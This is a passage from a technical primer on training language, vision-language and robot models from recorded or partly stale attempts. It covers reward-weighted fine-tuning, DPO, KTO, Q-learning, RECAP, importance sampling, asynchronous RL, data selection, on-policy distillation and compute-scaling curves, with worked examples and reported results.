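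Imitating successful attempts also copies poor choices that succeeded by luck. Suppose a robot uses a careful grip half the time, which succeeds in 90% of attempts, and a hasty grip the other half, which succeeds in 60%. The overall success rate is 75%. Among the successes, 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 60% used the careful grip. A robot that imitates the successes perfectly will still use the hasty grip 40% of the time, and its success rate will rise only to 78%.

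*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a way to use failures without imitating them. When a robot fails, the method takes up to three seconds of the recording from just before the end, finds similar moments in successful attempts, and samples those moments more often in training. On a task of packing a phone into its box, with 16 robots collecting data, this raised the success rate from 79.2% to 86.7%, while sampling the successes uniformly lowered it to 64.2%. With more robots, up to 96 on the packing task, the average success rate over five tasks rose from 81.0% to 97.3%. The robots kept collecting attempts during training, so this isn't a fixed batch, but the drop to 64.2% shows that imitating a model's own successes can make it worse.

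### How far reweighting can go

Instead of discarding failures, a method can give them less weight. The theory behind this asks which policy earns the highest expected score without moving too far from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the one that produced the batch:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\beta$ sets how strongly to penalise the difference between the two policies. To solve this, define

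$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this for the score turns the objective into

$$-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z.$$

The second term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the first is at most 0 and equals 0 when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the reference policy with each attempt reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$.

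When scores are 0 or 1, every success gets the weight $e^{1/\beta}$ and every failure gets 1, so the new pass rate is

$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the weight on a success is $e^2 = 7.39$, and the pass rate rises to 0.739/(0.739 + 0.9) = 0.45.

| Original pass rate | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
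| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Reward-weighted fine-tuning* is meant to produce this policy by fine-tuning on every attempt with the weight $e^{r/\beta}$. In a batch of 1,000 attempts with 100 successes, $\beta = 0.5$ gives the successes 45% of the total weight. The model still imitates the failures, but less than it would with equal weights. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the failures' share also approaches 0, and the method becomes fine-tuning on successes only. *Advantage-weighted regression* (AWR) works the same way but uses each action's estimated advantage instead of the score.

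As with fresh attempts, no weight can reinforce something the reference policy never does, so the last row stays at 0. A finite batch can also miss rare behaviours. One that occurs once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 37% chance of being absent from a batch of 1,000. The model may still solve tasks on which the batch has no successes by generalising from other tasks, but only if the batch shows the necessary skills there. *SOLAR-RL* (2026), which uses recorded data to simulate interaction for computer-use agents, lists its dataset's coverage as its first limitation.

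### Pairs and single examples

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of attempts at the same task, one better than the other. It starts from the expression above for the score in terms of $\pi^*$. The unknown $\beta \log Z$ is the same for both attempts, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. DPO assumes that the probability of preferring the chosen attempt $y_c$ to the rejected attempt $y_r$ is $\sigma(r(y_c) - r(y_r))$, where $\sigma$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Putting the trained policy in place of $\pi^*$ gives the loss

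$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) can learn from a fixed batch without a reward model or new attempts. It trains on pairs, each made up of a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same question. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that a lower loss doesn't guarantee a higher expected reward. The loss depends only on how much training widens the gap between the two attempts' log-probabilities. For example, suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training lowers the log-probability of the correct attempt by 5 and that of the incorrect one by 25. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, even though the model is now about 150 times less likely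 to produce the correct attempt.

Mixed preference optimization, a method from the developers of the InternVL vision-language models, guards against this by adding two terms to DPO. The first classifies each attempt as good or bad on its own. The second is ordinary fine-tuning on the good attempt, which opposes any fall in its probability. Lanchantin and colleagues saw no benefit from adding a fine-tuning term to DPO, but they tested it on text, with regularly refreshed attempts. The probabilities of their correct responses also weren't falling much, so the fine-tuning term could matter more for a fixed batch.

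Pairs are often unavailable because a user may rate one answer without seeing another, and two robot attempts rarely start from the same arrangement of objects. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) therefore learns from single examples labelled good or bad. It compares the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of each example with a reference point, which estimates how far the policy has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ overall. Training moves the log-ratios of good examples above this point and those of bad examples below it, with smaller updates once they are far past it. KTO can use a task on which every recorded attempt failed, which DPO has to skip, although the policy can learn only what to avoid from such a task.

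### Estimating the value of each action

The methods above treat an attempt as a whole. A *Q-function* instead estimates the chance of eventual success after a particular action in a particular situation, which lets a model combine parts of different attempts. In one recording, an agent might quickly open the right app and then tap the wrong button. In another, it might reach the same app by a long detour and finish the task. A Q-function can learn from the second attempt that opening the app is valuable, then credit the quick route in the first.

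Training usually works backwards from the outcome, valuing each action as its immediate reward plus the value of the best next action. In a fixed batch, that next action may be one nobody tried, so its value has to be estimated. Suppose ten untried actions each have a true value of 0.5, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Training uses the highest estimate, which will be about 0.65 on average. It then passes this overestimate back to earlier steps, and there are no new attempts to correct it.

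*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* describes two standard remedies. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) lowers the value estimates for actions outside the dataset. Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) never evaluates such actions and estimates a situation's value from the better actions the dataset records for it.

Device control was an early test of these ideas for vision-language models. *DigiRL* (2024) trained an agent first on existing data, then on new attempts on emulated Android phones. The agent succeeded at 67.2% of tasks, compared with 38.5% for CogAgent, a model with 18 billion parameters. It also beat the best earlier method based on imitating successes by more than 9%.

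In *Digi-Q*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed the online phase. They first fine-tuned a vision-language model to recognise how actions change the screen, because an untuned model often couldn't tell, for example, whether a click would open a new page. They then froze it and trained a small Q-function on its internal features. For each recorded screen, the agent proposes several actions, the Q-function ranks them, and the agent learns to imitate the best one. This improved on the best earlier offline method by 21.2% in relative terms. The success labels came from another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the Q-function also learned from any wrong labels.

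### Asking for a better action

RECAP, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, turns outcome labels into an instruction. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe three steps:

1. Robots attempt the task, and a person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. A person may also take over to correct a mistake.
2. A value function learns to predict, from the camera images, how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts get a large penalty.
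3. The policy trains on all the data, with the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" before each action, depending on whether the action improved the prediction by more than a threshold.

When the robot is in use, its input always includes "Advantage: positive". In the example of the two grips, a value function would predict 75% success before the grip, 90% after a careful one and 60% after a hasty one. Only the careful grip would get the positive label, so a robot that follows the label perfectly would succeed 90% of the time, compared with 78% for a robot that imitates successful attempts.

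The policy also trains on some actions without the label, so it learns both what the batch usually contains and what its better actions look like. The method can then sample from

$$\hat\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid \text{positive})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

In this formula, $\beta$ sets the strength, and $\beta = 1$ means asking for a positive action. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets is proportional to the probability that an action gets the positive label, so RECAP is another way of reweighting recorded behaviour and has the same limit as the others. Its practical advantage for robots is that it doesn't need the exact probability of an action, which is hard to calculate for the many robot policies that generate movements by gradually refining random noise.

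Amin and colleagues repeated the three steps, adding new attempts each round. For folding T-shirts and shorts, four robots collected 300 attempts per round without corrections. For assembling boxes, each round had 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections. Training on the robots' attempts more than doubled successes per hour for diverse laundry and for making espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. In a separate test of one frequent laundry mistake, two rounds of 600 attempts raised success to 97%.

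They also trained with AWR and a version of PPO on the same laundry data. Both produced far fewer successes per hour than RECAP. AWR gives little weight to much of the data and produced slow policies, while PPO needed very small updates to stay stable on old attempts.

RECAP doesn't always help. In the fleet study, the success rate on phone packaging was 79.2% for the starting policy and 75.0% after one round of RECAP. The team was testing RECAP against its own method and had adapted it to a different robot, so the result doesn't show how well the original would have done.

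### Several methods on the same batch

*OVOGO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on fixed batches, each with 100 robot attempts and 50 human demonstrations per simulated task. Within each benchmark, all methods started from the same policy.

| Success rate, average of three runs | RoboTwin | DexJoCo | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.7% | 27.5% | 71.4% |
| Imitating successes | 54.1% | 27.6% | 75.1% |
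| RECAP | 64.2% | 29.0% | 76.1% |
| Choosing the best of 8 actions, no policy training | 64.2% | 29.7% | 74.0% |
| LWD | 67.1% | 32.4% | 75.2% |
| OVOGO | 68.2% | 36.9% | 78.4% |

Imitating successes lowered the success rate on RoboTwin, barely changed it on DexJoCo and raised it on LIBERO. LWD, from *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), trains a Q-function, then moves the policy towards the regularised optimum, using the Q-value in place of the score. The gradient of the Q-function gives the direction in which to change each action.

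OVOGO instead has the current policy generate eight new actions for each recorded moment. Ten Q-functions score them, and the policy learns only from actions that all ten score above the group's average or all ten score below it. Generating actions takes only computation, so the method can produce new ones without running the robot again. But the policy does not train in the new situations those actions would lead to, because the recorded situations stay the same.

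The Q-functions must score actions that no robot has tried. Training them only on recorded outcomes gave almost no gain on RoboTwin, with a success rate of 61.0%. The method therefore also creates two altered versions of each successful action, one changed slightly and one changed more, and trains the Q-functions to rank the original first and the larger change last. This assumes that larger changes make actions worse, which holds on average. Perturbing the starting policy's actions lowered its success rate from 60.7% to 56.1%, and doubling the perturbation lowered it to 49.4%. Training on these comparisons alone gave 55.9%, so the method needs both kinds of training.

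OVOGO's lead over LWD on RoboTwin is about the size of the variation between runs, but its lead on DexJoCo is clearer. The comparison with RECAP does not isolate the training method, because Yang and colleagues updated the whole model for RECAP, but for OVOGO they updated only the part that generates actions. On a real robot stacking blocks, OVOGO succeeded in 16 of 20 trials, RECAP and LWD in 13 each, and the starting policy in 9. Two equally good methods would often differ by three successes in 20 trials.

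### Correcting for an older model

Another approach keeps the ordinary policy gradient and corrects for the fact that another policy made the attempts. If policy $\mu$ made them, multiplying each one by $\pi_\theta(y)/\mu(y)$ gives the right average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}\, r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

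In *importance sampling*, an attempt counts double if the current model is twice as likely as the old one to produce it. The method needs the probabilities that the old model assigned, which recordings of people or of another company's agent don't include.

The weight of a whole attempt is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences build up:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}, \qquad 1.001^{10{,}000} \approx 22{,}000.$$

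If the current model gives every token of a 10,000-token attempt a probability just 0.1% higher, the attempt gets a weight of about 22,000. In a batch with 63 other attempts that each have a weight of 1, it would make up 99.7% of the total weight. If every probability were 0.1% lower, its weight would be only 0.00005. These weights are extreme because the small differences all go in the same direction. If each probability were randomly 0.1% higher or lower, the differences would mostly cancel, and the weight would typically be within about 10% of 1.

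Practical methods accept some bias to avoid such extreme weights:

- *Truncation* caps the weight, for example at 2.
- *Token-level ratios*, as in PPO and GRPO, ignore how the old model's earlier tokens changed what came next.
- *Sequence-level ratios*, as in GSPO, take the geometric mean of the token ratios. In the example above, this brings 22,000 back to 1.001.
- *Staleness limits* discard attempts from a model that is too many updates old.

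Lanchantin and colleagues note that the usual proof for PPO's token-level ratios relies on a separate advantage for each step. GRPO uses a single advantage for the whole response, so the proof doesn't apply. They therefore used GRPO only on fresh attempts.

### Training while the model is still generating

Training that generates new attempts often uses old ones too. If sampling and training take turns, a single slow attempt can leave thousands of GPUs idle. *Asynchronous RLHF* (2024) proposed generating new responses while training on earlier ones. Large systems now commonly run sampling and training on separate GPUs, a design that Interconnects' *5 useful things you'll learn in my new post-training textbook (shipping now!)* describes as central to modern reinforcement learning. Such runs are partly off-policy because the model changes between generating an attempt and training on it.

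The software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them can assign different probabilities to the same token, even when both use identical parameters. Yao, Liu and colleagues found tokens to which one program gave a probability of 1 and the other 0. Training that looks fully on-policy may therefore be partly off-policy.

*Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two sources of error. The effect of older parameters changes smoothly, and ordinary importance weights on each token can correct it. The mismatch between programs fluctuates, and the weights don't remove it, so the team makes the two programs calculate identical probabilities. With this change, training stayed stable for 20,000 updates, and the model could learn from attempts that were 64 updates old. Training steps ran 2.40 times as fast as in synchronous training.

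Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, argues that completely removing the mismatch slows generation too much. According to Ryabinin, the harm comes mainly from a small, persistent bias that accumulates with each update, and adding a correction term to the gradient cancels it. In models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, the correction matched or beat importance sampling when the generating model used low-precision numbers. On old attempts, combining the two worked better than importance sampling alone.

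The dispute is partly about how much exact agreement slows generation, which depends on the model and the software. Shen and colleagues report a slowdown of 8.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which seems modest. The correction term may still be useful where developers want low precision for speed, which exact agreement would rule out.

### A fixed batch against fresh attempts

Lanchantin and colleagues measured the value of fresh attempts by varying how often the model that generated them received the latest parameters. They used the text-only model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In offline DPO, the generating model was never updated, so all the attempts came from the starting model.

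| Training | Parameters refreshed | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| DPO | Never | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO | Every 100 updates | 58.9% | |
| DPO | Every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO | Every update | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | Every update | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Training on the fixed batch gave 56% of the gain from fully online DPO on mathematics and 46% on open-ended requests. Occasionally refreshing the batch recovered most of the rest. On mathematics, the differences among the four refreshed runs are within measurement error. On open-ended requests, the team found refreshing every 100 updates too unstable with its settings, so the tolerable delay depends on the task. A learned reward model scored the responses to those requests, and they grew longer as training exploited its tendency to give longer responses higher scores, although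 the AlpacaEval figures adjust for length.

Robot training in rounds follows a similar pattern, with a much longer gap between data refreshes. On T-shirts and shorts, RECAP's first round raised the success rate above 90%, and the second mainly made the robot faster. Box assembly needed more data, and its output per hour fell after the first round before rising to twice the starting level after the second. Yang and colleagues also found that both RECAP and OVOGO kept improving on RoboTwin over three rounds of new attempts. Each round added more data as well as fresher data, so these experiments can't separate the two effects as the text experiment does.

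LWD trains on a fixed batch of stored data first, then keeps updating the policy with new attempts from a fleet of 16 robots, using the same objective in both phases. One policy reached an average success rate of 95% on eight tasks, including brewing tea and making cocktails. The new attempts typically took only a few hours of robot time.

Computer-use agents can also combine old and new attempts, but simply mixing them can fail. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Off-Policy to On-Policy* that expert attempts differ too much from what the trained model would do, even after conversion to the same format. Their method first uses the expert attempts to obtain successful ones that the model can produce itself, then stores an example for each task and updates it as the model improves. This raised the success rate of UI-TARS-1.5-7B from 22.87% to 32.13% on OSWorld-Verified, a newer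 version of the desktop benchmark, and from 5.74% to 10.30% on held-out tasks. Both gains include the effect of training on new attempts.

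## Which methods get more learning from the same data and compute?

A method can be efficient by one measure and inefficient by another. Suppose two training runs reach the same score. Run A makes 400 updates, each using eight attempts at each of 128 tasks. Run B makes only 200 updates, each using 16 attempts at each of 128 tasks. Every attempt is 5,000 tokens long. An update takes 5 minutes of computation per 1,024 attempts, plus 3 minutes to wait for the slowest attempt and copy the new parameters.

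| Count | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks shown | 51,200 | 25,600 |
| Attempts | 409,600 | 409,600 |
| Generated tokens | 2.0 billion | 2.0 billion |
| Judgments, one per attempt | 409,600 | 409,600 |
| Judgments, one per pair in a group | 1.4 million | 3.1 million |
| Hours | 53 | 43 |

Run B is twice as efficient per task and somewhat faster, but no more efficient per attempt. FLOPs scale roughly with the token count, so they don't change either. If a judge compares every pair of attempts, Run B needs more than twice as many judgments.

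The number of attempts per task may matter little. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, varied the number from 8 to 32 on text-only mathematics while keeping the total number of attempts per update fixed. Performance at each level of compute barely changed, even though the runs with 32 attempts per task used a quarter as many tasks per update as those with 8.

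### Choosing the tasks

Many developers choose tasks by difficulty so that more groups of attempts contain both successes and failures. *SoTA with Less* (2025) measures the difficulty of an image question by how many rounds of search a vision-language model needs to solve it, and trains on about 11,000 hard questions out of 70,000. This makes the training set much smaller, but the search must first run the model on all 70,000 questions.

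The quality of the training data matters as well as its difficulty. For *Vero*, Sarch and colleagues started with more than 250 datasets. About 100 passed basic checks on size, image resolution and answer format, and 59 of those also passed a manual inspection. The table compares the gains from these datasets with those from two other sources.

| Source of the training tasks | Science and mathematics | Charts and text in images |
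|---|---|---|
| The selected datasets | +4.6 | +3.4 |
| FineVision, an existing collection | +2.9 | +1.9 |
| Random choice from all the candidates | −0.2 | +2.5 |

Choosing tasks at random produced no gain in science and mathematics, but on charts it did better than FineVision. Careful selection therefore seems to help most where many of the candidate tasks are unsuitable.

The team also compared ways of mixing the task categories. When they trained Qwen3-VL-8B, giving every category an equal share gained 5.8 points on average. Giving more weight to harder categories gained 5.2, as did giving more to categories with larger images. Favouring categories with longer reasoning gained 4.8. Charts accounted for about two thirds of the lead that equal shares had over difficulty weighting, which did slightly better on mathematics and recognition. The differences are small enough that another training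 run might change the order.

Giving each task category an equal share of tasks divides compute very unequally, because some categories produce much longer responses. After training on a single category, Qwen3-VL-8B generated an average of 1,983 words per response on spatial tasks and 76 on recognition tasks. If response lengths stayed the same in a mixed run, spatial, chart and science tasks would make up half of the tasks but 89% of the generated text, while recognition tasks would produce only 1.3% of the text.

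### Why one category isn't enough

When Sarch and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 100,000 tasks from each category separately, training on one category often lowered scores on the others. Training on science and mathematics lowered the score for locating, counting and searching by 3.3 points, and training on spatial tasks lowered it by 4.3. The score for captions and instructions fell by 15.8 to 35.5 points after training on any other category. Some scores rose, such as the one for science and mathematics, which gained 3.5 points after training on spatial tasks.

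Training on a mixture of all six categories, also with 100,000 tasks in total, raised scores in every category by 0.3 to 4.2 points. Sarch and colleagues describe this comparison as controlled for compute, but they fixed only the number of tasks. Response lengths differed, so the single-category runs must have used very different amounts of compute.

The team also compared their data with three other open datasets over 600 updates, plotting scores against FLOPs. Their dataset scored highest in five of six categories, leading by 13.7 points in captions and instructions and by 6.7 in locating, counting and searching. In the sixth, science and mathematics, it scored 45.3, compared with 47.0 for ViRL39K. ViRL39K has only 39,000 tasks, so in that category it was more efficient per distinct task as well as per FLOP.

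Three models continued to improve with more tasks, gaining an average of 4.3 points on three benchmarks between the first 100,000 tasks and the end of a single pass through all 600,000. Chart reasoning improved by 5.7 points, while counting improved by only 1.6 because counting scores had nearly levelled off.

The choice of data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. In shorter runs on five categories, GSPO averaged 54.7, while GRPO and DAPO both averaged 54.3. Reinforcement learning also improved the model much more than supervised fine-tuning on the same tasks. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B to give the reference answers directly raised its average by 0.4 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by 4.8. But reinforcement learning needed far more computation per task, because the model had to write several reasoned attempts at each one.

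### Spending less on attempts and updates

Other methods keep the dataset and save on something else, or reduce the need for a dataset. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes several kinds.

| Method | What it saves | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Predict which tasks will give uniform groups, and skip them (GRESO) | Attempts | Past results for each task |
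| Train only on the attempts whose rewards vary most (PODS) | Computation for updates | All the attempts and their scores |
| Generate new tasks aimed at the model's weaknesses (SwS) | Collecting tasks | Reliable answers to the new tasks |
| Let models create tasks for themselves or each other | Outside data | Attempts, and a way to score them |

With pass-or-fail scores, the most varied subset has equal numbers of successes and failures. For example, if four of 16 attempts succeed, PODS could keep the four successes and four of the failures. This halves the computation for the update, but all 16 attempts still have to be generated. It also makes the task look easier than it is, because the success rate in the subset is 50% instead of 25%. If training recalculates the advantages within the subset, each success gets an advantage of +1 instead of +1.73.

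*Vision-Zero* (2025) trains vision-language models on a game with two rounds of clues and one round of decisions. It reports 3.3 times the training efficiency of GRPO on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 6.4 times on InternVL3-8B. It attributes this partly to each game containing several actions to learn from. Because a game contains more actions than one attempt at a question, the advantage would look smaller if counted per action.

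### A score for every token

*On-policy distillation* saves attempts by getting more information from each one. The model being trained, called the student, writes an attempt, and a stronger model, the teacher, calculates the probability it would have given each token. The loss for token $y_t$ is

$$\ell_t = \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

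Training uses $-\ell_t$ as the token's advantage, so it raises the probability of tokens that are more likely under the teacher than under the student and lowers the probability of those that are less likely. Averaged over the student's next-token distribution, the loss is the KL divergence from the student to the teacher, which is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

In the earlier attempt at the sales question, the model read both bars correctly but subtracted incorrectly. A teacher that can see the chart might score that attempt as follows.

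| What the student writes | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage from distillation | Advantage from GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March is 40 | 0.50 | 0.90 | +0.59 | −0.58 |
| January is 25 | 0.56 | 0.90 | +0.47 | −0.58 |
| The difference is 25 | 0.05 | 0.001 | −3.91 | −0.58 |
| Final answer: 25 | 0.99 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.58 |

The final answer gets almost no penalty, because both models give it a high probability after the faulty subtraction. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* shows the same pattern in a real response, where the teacher penalised the phrases that led to the student's mistake but not the wrong final answer.

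A pass-or-fail score gives at most one bit of information per attempt, while the information from distillation grows with the number of tokens. The teacher model can also score an unfinished attempt, and it needs only one pass over the text, which is much faster than generating it.

### How much distillation saves

The reported savings are large, but each comparison leaves something out.

| Comparison, on text-only mathematics | Reported saving | What the figure leaves out |
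|---|---|---|
| Distillation and reinforcement learning, by the Qwen team | 1,800 GPU-hours instead of 17,920 | Training the teacher |
| Distillation and further fine-tuning on a teacher's responses | 9 to 30 times fewer FLOPs | The fine-tuning result is an extrapolation |
| Distilling a model trained with reinforcement learning back into its own starting point | 50 to 100 times less compute | The reinforcement learning that produced the teacher |

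In the Qwen comparison, distillation also gave the better model, which scored 74.4% on AIME 2024 compared with 67.6%. In the second comparison, the saving is a factor of 9 if the teacher's responses already exist and about 30 if they must be generated.

On-policy distillation saves compute over reinforcement learning only when a teacher already exists or can train several students. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a set of notes on later research, describes the factor of 50 to 100 as an efficiency gain over reinforcement learning. But if the developer must first train the teacher with reinforcement learning, the two stages together use 1% to 2% more compute than reinforcement learning alone.

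Thinking Machines Lab also distilled the teacher into the student using a single math problem. The student nearly matched the teacher on AIME 2024 after 5,120 attempts at that problem. The earlier experiment that trained on one problem with outcome rewards used about two million attempts. The two experiments used different models, but a teacher that scores every token reduces the number of attempts needed.

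Distillation, however, requires a teacher that already has the skill, and the teacher has often learned it from outcome rewards. Thinking Machines Lab describes reinforcement learning as a search for strategies and distillation as a shortcut for learning a strategy once it has been found. A student can also copy its teacher's mistakes. If the teacher misreads small bars in charts, its scores will push the student to misread them too.

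VESSL AI's *How open models actually learn new abilities in 2026* describes a shift towards on-policy distillation in training open models that year. One variant, listed in the primer *Knowledge Distillation*, uses several teachers. A developer can train one specialist model in mathematics and another in reading charts, then have each score the student's attempts at tasks in its specialty. This could avoid some of the harm that Sarch and colleagues saw from training on one category, but the developer still has to train each specialist.

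### Teaching a vision-language model with text

*VOLD* (Bousselham, Kuehne and Schmid, 2025) used the text-only model Qwen3-8B as a teacher for the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The two models share a token vocabulary, so the teacher can score the student's text. All the training tasks were also text-only.

The student first imitated the teacher's written solutions. It then trained on math problems using GRPO with a distillation term added to the objective. The table shows the average score across eight image benchmarks.

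| Training | Average of eight | MMStar (general) | LogicVista (visual logic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9 | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| Imitating the teacher | 33.7 | 49.7 | 28.9 |
| Imitating the teacher, then GRPO | 39.1 | 50.5 | 38.3 |
| Imitating the teacher, then GRPO with distillation | 42.8 | 55.2 | 45.0 |
| Imitating DeepSeek-R1, then GRPO | 40.8 | 55.2 | 41.1 |
| Imitating DeepSeek-R1, then GRPO with distillation | 40.8 | 55.1 | 41.2 |

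Distillation added 3.7 points when the student had first been trained to imitate the same teacher, but nothing when it had been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Bousselham and colleagues conclude that the student and teacher must produce similar text before distillation can help, because a teacher's predictions are less informative on text unlike its own.

The gain of 3.7 points probably overstates the benefit. The team didn't check the teacher's solutions for correctness, whereas DeepSeek-R1's had been checked. Imitating the teacher's solutions made the student worse, so distillation may have partly repaired that damage. The full method scored 2.0 points higher than the best recipe without distillation.

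Two models trained from the same starting point on image questions averaged 39.4 and 39.9, even though their training data overlapped with some of the benchmarks. Text-only training can therefore be an efficient way to raise scores on image benchmarks, as the blind gains in geometry also suggest. However, the MMStar score stayed slightly below its starting level. The teacher never saw an image, so it could only help the student reason.

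Bousselham and colleagues describe the extra computation as minimal because both parts of the objective use the same attempts. By the usual estimate, a model needs two calculations per parameter to process a token and six to train on it. An 8-billion-parameter teacher would then add about 50% to the calculations needed to sample from and train this student. The percentage increase in time would be smaller because the teacher reads all the tokens in parallel.

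### When a model teaches itself

In *self-distillation*, the teacher is another version of the same model, or the same model with extra information $c$ in its prompt. With extra information, the advantage of a token is

$$A_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Suppose all eight attempts at the sales question misread the March bar as 45, so GRPO provides no learning signal. The model then recomputes the token probabilities for the same attempts, this time with a note that the bar is at 40. If the probability of writing 45 falls from 0.60 to 0.02, that token gets an advantage of −3.4. The model doesn't need a successful attempt to learn this way, but a person or some other source must supply the note.

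But if the bar is too blurred to read, the note would push the model towards saying 40 without any visual basis, when it would be better to learn to zoom in or admit uncertainty. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues say in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* that it remains unclear when a teacher's scores help or hurt, and what extra information a self-teacher should receive.

Distillation from an earlier version of a model can restore abilities that later training has damaged. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data, which lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original model raised that score to 83%, and the score on questions about the documents also rose, from 36% to 41%.

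Self-distillation can also reduce the number of tokens a model uses at inference. LMSYS (2026) applied it to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B without a reward for correct answers, and the student learned to reason more briefly while maintaining its performance. The experiment ran on one machine with eight GPUs.

Distillation may work less well on long tasks. *On Policy Distillation* describes research that found the teacher's token-by-token scores surprisingly brittle on such tasks. An agent's early mistake can lead it into situations the teacher would rarely reach, where the teacher's judgment of the next token may be a poor guide to finishing the task.

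### Predicting the return on more compute

A method that learns fastest in a short run may not be the best in a long one. Khatri and colleagues model the pass rate $R$ on held-out tasks as a function of compute $C$:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed to achieve half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose two methods both start at 0.40 with $B = 2$. The faster one has a ceiling of 0.52 and a $C_{\text{mid}}$ of 1,000 GPU-hours, while the slower one has a ceiling of 0.61 and a $C_{\text{mid}}$ of 3,000 GPU-hours.

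| GPU-hours | Faster method | Slower method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.460 | 0.421 |
| 3,000 | 0.508 | 0.505 |
| 10,000 | 0.519 | 0.593 |

A developer who stopped at 1,000 GPU-hours would choose the wrong method, but fitting the curve to the early results can reveal this if the fit is accurate. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter text model, and the results over the next 50,000 closely followed the prediction. Their recipe, ScaleRL, combines existing techniques. Three repeated runs gave an error margin of about 0.02 for the ceiling.

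They found that some choices raise the performance ceiling, including larger batches, longer reasoning and larger models. Llama 4 Scout, which has 16 experts and uses 17 billion parameters per token, overtook the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Other choices, such as how to normalise advantages, mainly change how quickly training approaches the ceiling. The effect of a change also depends on the rest of the recipe. Calculating the final layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in their basic setup, but removing the higher precision from the full recipe made little difference on the same model.

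Later work gives reasons for caution. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted this curve and a straight line in $\log C$ to the first 200 training steps of a 14-billion-parameter text model. Both fitted almost perfectly, though only the curve has a ceiling. Over the next 150 steps, a run on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while a run on mathematics and code began to level off. Predictions remained accurate on mathematics at nearly twice the compute but were less reliable on coding and planning.

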